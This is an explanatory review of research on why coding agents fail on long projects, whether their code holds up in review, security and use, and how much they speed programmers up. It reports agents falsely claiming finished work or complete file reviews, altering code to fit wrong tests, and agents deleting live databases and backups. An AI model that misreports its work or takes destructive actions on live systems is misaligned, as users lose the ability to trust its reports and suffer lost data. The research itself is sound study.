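Coding agents fail on long projects partly because more steps give them more chances to make a mistake. They also get many steps wrong without noticing, then build on the faulty code. Failures therefore cluster, so simple calculations that assume steps fail independently are badly wrong.

### The half-life model

Marcus's argument about compounding errors uses the simplest model of a long task, in which each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, so the agent completes the task with probability pⁿ.

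Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of this model based on time. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the work, so it has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

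The half-life model fitted METR's results from early 2025 about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. The model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes from a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27.

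In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve:

chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

λ sets the time scale, and k shows how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, the estimate for agents is encouraging for long projects, because it means an agent that gets through the start becomes steadily less likely to fail.

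But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from a curve like this what happens within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 56% on two-hour tasks, a relative fall of 22%. Between four and eight hours, the average falls by about 8% for each extra hour, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier kind of task. The failure rate therefore seems to decline as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

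Zhao found a way to use repeated runs to test whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, the agent should succeed twice in a row on a two-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a four-hour task, even when easy and hard tasks are mixed together. If the two successes in a row are more common, the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

No model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. In METR's older data, the rate appeared to rise for all five leading models. In the newer data, the apparent rise disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. A rising rate could mean that errors accumulate, or that longer tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the same task at several lengths.

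### Projects of five to 15 steps

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) of the AI company Klavis AI graded agents at every stage of a long project. Their benchmark has 69 tasks, each with five to 15 steps (8.3 on average). In one task, the agent writes a Java program that runs code written in version 5.1 of the Lua language, then updates the program for each new version up to 5.5.

Each step has a time limit of two to four hours and its own verifier. The agent starts each step from the code it left at the end of the previous one, even if it failed that step. It solves the task only if it passes every step. Nine AI models attempted each task four times, and the table shows five of them. The third column is the solve rate the simple model predicts for eight independent steps.

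| Model | Steps passed | Predicted solve rate | Actual solve rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 1.1% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 0.3% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 0.07% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 0.03% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 0.00001% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Average of all nine | 35.2% | 0.02% | 8.7% | 17.2% |

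On average, models passed 35.2% of the steps. If the steps were independent, models would pass all eight steps about 0.02% of the time (0.352⁸), but the actual solve rate was about 370 times higher. Averaging strong and weak models together explains little of the gap, since calculating the prediction separately for each model and averaging the results raises it only to about 0.2%.

The steps are clearly not independent, since successes are concentrated in some attempts and failures in others. For example, an agent that passed every step in 18.5% of its attempts, and 47% of the steps in the rest, would have the same step rate and solve rate as Claude Opus 5.5.

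One reason is that some tasks are much easier than others. No model solved 38 of the 69 tasks, including 16 of the 20 that involve upgrading a program through successive versions. Agents also did better after passing a step. They passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. If agents pass the first step 41% of the time (the pass rate in the first fifth of the tasks) and each later step 70.2% of the time after a pass, they would complete an eight-step task about 3.4% of the time, which is much closer to 8.7%. The remaining gap may be because an agent that has passed several steps is usually working on a task that suits it.

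A task about Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network, shows how strong the clustering can be. The agent has to write a tool that processes transactions, then update it through 14 versions of Ethereum's rules. Multiplying the pass rates for the 14 steps gives a success rate of about one in 30 million, but three of the 36 attempts succeeded. Only three attempts passed the 13th step, which had the lowest pass rate, so those three must be the ones that passed every step.

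In the 18 tasks about making software faster, a step passes only if the agent's code beats the speed-up of a reference solution. In 88% of the failed steps in those tasks, the code produced correct output but was not fast enough, so the low solve rates do not mean that the code was usually broken.

### How the work goes wrong

**Agents often stop early.** Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the typical failed step left between 77 and 93 minutes unused. On a task about PDAL, a library for processing 3D scans, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It kept this behavior because the previous release's code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

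More time would not necessarily help. When the same model passed a step in some sessions and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. An agent can use extra time only if it recognises that something is wrong, and even then it may stop early. In 26% of failed steps, the agent named a failing check or a missing feature in its final report but still stopped with time left (a median of 66 minutes).

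**Agents test against their own misreadings.** In one attempt to write a program that lays out web pages, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but gave the wrong size to "floats", boxes that text flows around. Only two of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. Writing more tests may not solve this, because an agent that misunderstands the specification will write tests with the same misunderstanding.

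Zeng and colleagues found that successful attempts at the same steps used an independent check more often than failed attempts did. On a task about encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built a separate test suite called BoGo, fixed the bugs it exposed, and passed. Gemini 4 Argon compared its program only with OpenSSL, an existing implementation, and failed.

**Agents explain away evidence of defects.** While Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server, one of its own tests conflicted with its code for moving messages. The agent changed the code to match the test, although the official specification in its workspace showed that the test was wrong. On a different task, Claude Fable 5.1 ran a type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data. The checker flagged 11 methods, and the agent judged them acceptable.

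### Reports of work that isn't finished

In 52% of failed steps on Multi-step SWE, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem. Agents reported the same in 73% of the steps they passed, so such a report is only weak evidence that a step passed. Across all models, 65% of steps failed, compared with 57% of those reported as complete. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative: 43% of its steps failed overall, but only 26% of those it reported as complete.

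Users also encounter this problem in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) studied real conversations between developers and agents. In one, a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and said this would ensure the tables existed. The errors returned when the user restarted the server, because the new code discarded every instruction it should have sent to the database.

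The researchers checked 435 reports against the record of the agent's work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated success. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem. That average probably doesn't apply to all false claims, since it leaves out the ones that users never noticed.

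*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) looked for reports by AI agents that the agents' own records show to be false. This is a clearer fault than reporting success after misreading a specification, when nothing in the agent's records may contradict the report. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. They counted a file as read even if the agent had seen only one distinctive line of it.

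Agents still failed to read every file in 68% of runs. In 53% of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, in 28% it didn't mention the gap, and in only 20% it admitted it. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both several months behind the current leaders.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

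Software can catch many false reports by comparing them with the record. A detector that Yang and colleagues built from GPT-6 Astra scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. But such a detector can't find a fault that left no trace in the record.

### Whether agents recover from mistakes

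In the half-life model, a single failure ends the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how often real mistakes are fatal. Annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs covering software engineering, work in a computer terminal, and biological data analysis. The researchers released some of these annotated runs as a benchmark called Traverse.

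Agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, and in 38.5% of those runs they never acknowledged the first one. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it only about one time in seven. In software engineering, agents got 40.4% of steps wrong after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one.

Errors therefore tend to follow errors, as they do on Multi-step SWE, but the cause is equally hard to determine. The first mistake may have made the next one more likely, or both may have happened because the task was hard. The researchers used an AI judge to classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share classified as new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, which suggests that earlier mistakes explain at least part of the pattern. A second AI judge agreed with the first fairly well.

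Feedback makes agents much more likely to recover from mistakes. Software engineering agents did not recognize their first mistake in their reasoning 76% of the time, but they still solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages showed them what was wrong. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to poorer feedback in terminal tasks, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

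A step can also look fine and still rest on an earlier error. In 84% of failed runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

Even strong models have trouble finding the first mistake in another agent's run. The best of six models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, found it in 27% of the software engineering runs. The researchers trained a much smaller model, Scout, on their annotations and used it to choose between several attempts at each task. This raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 90.2% without changing the agent.

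### Length or difficulty?

A lower success rate on longer tasks can have three causes, according to Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*. There are more steps to get right, the individual steps may be harder, and earlier work may make later steps harder. To separate the third from the first two, the researchers propose testing each step from a clean starting point and multiplying the results to get an expected success rate for the whole task. They then compare it with the actual rate:

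horizon residual = ln(expected rate / actual rate)

An agent that makes each of four repairs correctly 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its performance on separate repairs predicts. A residual near zero would mean that the number and difficulty of the steps were enough to explain the failures.

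The average rates from Multi-step SWE would give a residual of about −5.9, which would suggest that long projects help agents. This is an artefact of averaging over easy and hard tasks. Peng and colleagues say that evaluators should calculate the expected rate for each task before averaging, and use steps that start from clean code. Zeng and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results can't distinguish failures caused by hard steps from failures caused by earlier damage to the code.

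Their results do show that many agents fail before a project's length can matter much. Across the nine models, only 34.9% of attempts had passed every step so far in the first fifth of a task, falling to 9.0% in the last fifth. The first step is often the largest, since about half the tasks begin with an empty or nearly empty project. One task is to write a program that runs PHP code, and the reference solution to its first step is about 37,000 lines long.

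*ChainSWE* (2026) tests more directly whether earlier work causes later failures. It gives agents a series of bugs to fix in the same project. In one condition, researchers install the correct fixes for all the earlier bugs before the agent starts on the next. In another, the agent works on the code it has already changed.

Peng and colleagues report that agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. When agents started from their own code, they failed on later bugs 663 times, and 318 of those failures were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. The bugs were the same in both conditions, so the difference can't be due to harder steps. The agents' earlier work evidently caused a large share of the later failures, perhaps nearly half. But agents also failed on 41% of the bugs when the starting code was correct,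 so difficulty matters a great deal too.

An agent's earlier work could do this damage by leaving bugs behind or by making the code harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) looked at both. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each one, the agent has to extend its own program without seeing the tests or its earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later requires the tool to handle other languages. An agent that wrote the first version only for Python would have to rewrite much of it.

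The benchmark scores each checkpoint in three ways. The core score counts only the tests of features the instructions explicitly describe. The isolated score requires the agent to pass every test for the current checkpoint, and the strict score also requires it to pass all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The first row below comes from the original study, and the others come from a November 2026 copy of the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page.

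| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% |

GPT-6 Astra met the strict standard at 32 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. It passed all the new tests at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of those it failed at least one older test because it had introduced faults into existing features or left them there. The drop from the core score to the isolated score was larger, and came from failures on details and unusual cases in the current checkpoint. Earlier code may also have caused some of those failures.

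The agents' code became harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written projects. Over eight checkpoints, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded one program's main function from 38 lines to 240, mostly by repeating nearly identical code for each new option.

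However, messy code was probably not the main reason agents failed. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code did not improve the strict scores of the other two models they tested this way. But the problems have at most eight checkpoints, and the benefits of clean code might take longer to appear.

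## Does code that passes its tests hold up in review and in use?

Code that passes its tests often fails expert review or turns out to be open to attack. In a METR study of models from 2024 and 2025, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed their tests. On a new security benchmark, the best agent wrote code that was both correct and secure for only a quarter of the tasks. Studies of merged code report better results for AI, partly because reviewers had already rejected some of the code submitted.

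### What maintainers would merge

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed once the code passes the hidden tests, but in a real project a maintainer also has to accept the change. In March 2026, METR measured how much difference this makes by having four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 tasks. The code came from five models, the oldest a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which pull requests came from AI, and asked them to decide whether to accept each one as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests.

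Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points lower than test scores, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon on these tasks of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about eight minutes when it meant maintainer approval. Both estimates are rough because few of the tasks are long.

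The 68% human baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that interval, the adjusted score of the model with a 34% merge rate could be between 42% and 62%.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some fixes didn't solve the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejected fixes passed the tests and were rejected only for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

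Small objections from maintainers don't explain most of the gap between the models' test scores and their scores in review. METR tried a lower standard, counting a fix as good enough if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

A bigger problem is that the study compares first drafts with finished work. Human developers usually revise a change after reviewers comment on it, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems and does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. Feedback seems to help. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), three models of different sizes tried to repair changes that broke a project's architectural rules. A mid-size model given an outside checker's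 findings made twice as many successful repairs as the largest model did alone, at about a fifth of the cost. Without the checker, agents usually edited the code even when nothing was wrong with it.

The rejection rate may also be out of date, since every model in METR's study is more than a year old. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores in the study, but that result largely disappears when METR includes only the models that led at their release. The newer ExpertCrowd-SWE benchmark has maintainer-style rules, but they cover only the objections that each task's author anticipated, so they can't replace a new study.

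### Why working code can be unsafe

Suppose a website lets customers download an invoice by giving its file name. One functional test checks that requesting an existing invoice returns it, and another checks that requesting a missing one returns an error. A program that just adds the requested name to the invoice folder's path passes both. But if someone requests `../passwords.txt`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder", the same program may send them a file from outside the invoice folder.

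Functional tests check that a program does what it should with the inputs its author expected. A vulnerability is usually something extra the program does with other inputs, so a test will miss it unless somebody thought of the attack.

Researchers noticed this problem in the first AI coding tools. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming tasks with known security risks and found that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Perry and colleagues then found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure, although another user study partly contradicted their findings. In 2025, researchers using the BaxBench benchmark attacked whole web applications written by models and broke into about half of those that worked. The models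 in the Pearce, Perry and BaxBench studies are now well out of date.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six models from mid-2026. They took 150 real vulnerabilities in existing software, removed the code that contained each one, and asked agents to write it again. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks: writing a function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. One set of hidden tests checks that the code works, and another tries to exploit the vulnerability.

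The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but both worked and resisted the attack on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best. In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of data files. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 functional tests. But it read the files with a library's default settings, which let whoever wrote a file choose what kinds of objects the program would create. All four attacks succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed.

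Agents succeeded most often when the defence was part of ordinary careful programming. Across the six models, they succeeded on 34.3% of the tasks about memory safety, which often requires only a check that data fits in the space reserved for it. They succeeded on 0.7% of the tasks in which the program had to withhold private information. The instructions for those tasks didn't specify what was private, so a human programmer might also have failed, or might have asked for clarification.

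Wu and colleagues then repeated the test with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

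After a reminder about security, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions that resisted the attack rose from 28% to 53%. Much of the problem is evidently that the model doesn't account for security unless someone mentions it, but that doesn't explain the 47% that still had the flaw after the reminder.

The researchers chose places where programmers had already made a security mistake, and favoured the ones with the largest fixes, so these scores don't measure how much everyday AI code is secure. Because the original human code contained those mistakes, it would score zero on every task, and the benchmark can't show whether agents are better or worse than people. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen 3.8 Max helped to write the instructions and tests, but it ranked in the middle.

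The researchers' security experts also read 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Memorisation apparently lowered their scores here, although it can raise a model's score on a bug-fixing benchmark.

### How agents copy flaws from nearby code

Agents can also copy a vulnerability from the project they are working on. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. They ran each of 20 tasks in two versions of its project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check.

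All five agents wrote code that was much less secure when the surrounding code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 91% of its attempts when the surrounding code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The average drop was 35 percentage points, and every agent, including those running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, dropped by at least 25. In a separate test, agents wrote web applications in a folder that also held unrelated applications. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 points and secure ones raised it by 4.4, even though the agents had no need to look at them.

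The C and C++ tasks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91%, were easier to pass than the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, on which it scored 24.7%. The C and C++ code only had to compile and withstand one known attack, and all the flaws concerned memory safety, where agents do best.

Warning the agents not to copy bugs from existing code reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time, so a second look could prevent many of these vulnerabilities. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, however, so the result doesn't show how often agents would raise false alarms. Developers who already use AI reviewers have mixed experiences. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of those surveyed said AI comments missed important issues at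 least half the time.

### What happens after the merge

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons of AI and human code in real use. It covers pull requests that five coding agents and human programmers opened in popular public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan checked whether developers undid ("reverted") each merged change within 90 days. The middle column below is calculated from the study's counts.

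| Author | Share of pull requests merged | Merged changes reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76% | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and Devin's somewhat more often than human ones. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. These rates cover only code that projects merged. Projects merged fewer than half of Copilot's pull requests, so its ordinary revert rate is little evidence of the quality of the code that reviewers rejected. People may also give agents easier jobs. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages that developers attach to their changes, which misses bad code that someone rewrote without calling it a revert.

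Agents also did well on a simple measure of security. Kraishan searched the added code for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written directly into a program, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its pull requests were typically several times larger than the others. These results are consistent with the poor ones from Wu and colleagues, because a text search can't detect missing rules about who may see what.

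Studies disagree about how long AI-written code lasts before someone changes it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows that the answer can depend on the statistical method. The researchers analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 different ways. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works alone, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed developers changing its code sooner when the researchers treated each line as independent evidence. But a single edit often changes hundreds of lines in one project. Once the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 comparisons showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

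Code survival is also an ambiguous measure of quality, since developers may leave bad code alone because they don't understand it. The reason for a change is more informative. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab describe a study by Xia and Miller in which developers replaced AI and human code at similar rates, but changed the AI code to fix defects about 1.5 times as often as the human code. That result depends on how researchers identify defect fixes. Language models agreed with human judgements much more closely than simple keyword rules did.

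The largest comparison, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), covers 3.52 million code changes over a year at a company whose products have billions of users. The AI-written C++ copied data and reserved memory more than it needed to, and often used custom loops where a faster standard function existed. It took more effort to review and used 5% to 8% more computing power. Such code would pass an ordinary test, because its output is correct. Giving the models feedback about these inefficiencies cut the related warnings by 11.1%.

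Programmers describe similar problems. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of the developers surveyed had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain, and 59% found it very demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. But 83% said agents reduced their workload. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), practitioners described problems AI had introduced. Twenty answers concerned incorrect or invented code, 16 relying on AI too much, and seven trouble with debugging. Others mentioned duplicated code and security. Both surveys report impressions, and neither measures the extra maintenance.

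### Outages and lost data

An agent with access to live systems can do damage before anyone reviews its work. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some rental companies could not find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars.

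Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an agent that tried to fix a problem with login details by deleting a storage volume. The agent treated the volume as part of the test system, but it held the live data. One command was enough to delete it because the agent's access credentials worked on both the test and live systems, and the cloud host, Railway, asked for no confirmation. Railway also kept the backups on the same volume. A three-month-old backup survived, and the company had to reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

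The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but an explanation generated after the event is weaker evidence of the cause than the command itself. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the missing safeguards. An agent that guesses wrongly one time in a thousand is tolerable if the host asks for confirmation and keeps separate backups, but without either safeguard a single wrong guess can be ruinous.

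Newer models have made similar mistakes. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Backups saved only part of the data. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The cause was its handling of Windows "junctions", according to the headline of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but links to another one, so a program that empties it can delete the files in the linked folder.

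These cases show that agents can cause accidents, as people do when they delete the wrong database. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many times agents have worked on live databases without harm.

Most of the available percentages come from companies that sell a remedy. In a survey for the debugging company Undo, 81% of engineering leaders reported an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools within six months, according to *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey. The 300 respondents worked at large companies with complex, critical software, and the survey relied on their own accounts rather than incident records.

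Even if the 81% is accurate, the code could be fairly reliable. If each AI-written change independently has a one-in-600 chance of causing an incident, a company that merges 1,000 of them in six months has an 81% chance of at least one incident. Large companies may merge many more, and human-written changes cause outages too.

Figures per change are more useful. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* cites a report by the software vendor Cortex, in which pull requests per programmer rose by 20% and incidents per pull request rose by about 23%. Together, these imply nearly 50% more incidents per programmer. But the figures compare two periods, not AI-written code with human-written code, so anything else that changed between them could be responsible. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, tried to compare the two kinds of code and found more problems in the AI-written code,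 but it admitted that it was hard to confirm which code was AI-written. Its study also counted problems in proposed changes, and reviewers may have fixed many of these problems before they could cause an outage.

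## How much does AI speed up programmers and AI researchers?

A tool that makes mistakes can still save time if people can find and fix them quickly. By late 2026, AI was speeding up much programming and AI research, but estimates of the speedup ranged from less than twofold to twelvefold, largely because they measured different things. As recently as 2025, METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

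### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in popular open-source projects they regularly contributed to. The developers defined each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools such as Cursor Pro on it. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

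The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so programmers can evidently misjudge even the direction of the effect. The choice of measure also matters. METR researcher Thomas Kwa found that the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI wrote changes somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use it, so a study that counted lines of code would have recorded a gain.

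Sixteen people is a small sample, and these developers already knew their projects well, so they had less to learn from AI. An earlier trial at Google got the opposite result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 of the company's engineers each do the same complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. Both trials are now out of date because they tested tools from before mid-2025.

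### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR began a new experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. The main problem was that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up.

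According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers who took part in the trial withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, METR will measure no gain.

Developers had also started to run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour might record an hour for each agent's task, although they worked only one hour in total.

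Most of these problems would make AI look less helpful than it was. Becker and colleagues think developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data very weak evidence of how much more.

### How much checking costs

Whether an error-prone agent saves time depends on how long a person takes to check its work. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. With an agent, the person spends a minutes giving instructions and c minutes checking the result, which is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the person discards it and does the task by hand:

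expected time = a + c + (1 − p)T

The agent saves time only if a + c is less than pT. The table shows this for a two-hour task that takes ten minutes to explain.

| Chance the agent is right | Time to check | Expected time | Speed compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes | 72 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 20 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 130 minutes | 0.9 times |
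| 90% | 20 minutes | 42 minutes | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 60 minutes | 82 minutes | 1.5 times |

An agent that is right half the time, and whose work good tests can check in two minutes, saves more time than one that is right 90% of the time but whose work takes an hour to check. The formula also suggests why the experts in METR's 2025 trial gained so little. Someone who knows a project well can do a task quickly by hand, but to use an agent they still have to explain the task and read the agent's work.

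Real work often takes less of the person's time than this, because a failed attempt may contain code worth keeping, and the person can do something else while the agent runs. It can also take much more, because checks miss some mistakes. If a check misses a share m of the agent's mistakes, and each missed mistake later takes D minutes to repair, the expected time rises by about (1 − p)mD.

The agent that is right 90% of the time and needs 20 minutes of checking saves less time if the check misses one mistake in five. If each missed mistake takes 20 hours to fix, the average task takes 66 minutes instead of 42, which is still much faster than working without the agent. If each takes 100 hours, the average rises to 162 minutes, and the person would have done better without the agent. They may not notice this, especially if a colleague has to fix the mistake months later.

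TechRadar reports that agents have cut the time OpenAI's researchers need to try out experimental tools from several days to one, but that the agents often need close supervision. A hidden fault does little harm when the job is to build a quick trial version.

### Working alone and working with people

AI can speed up people's work even if it often fails to do that work alone. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They had particular trouble with research judgement, software quality and planning experiments, according to TechRadar.

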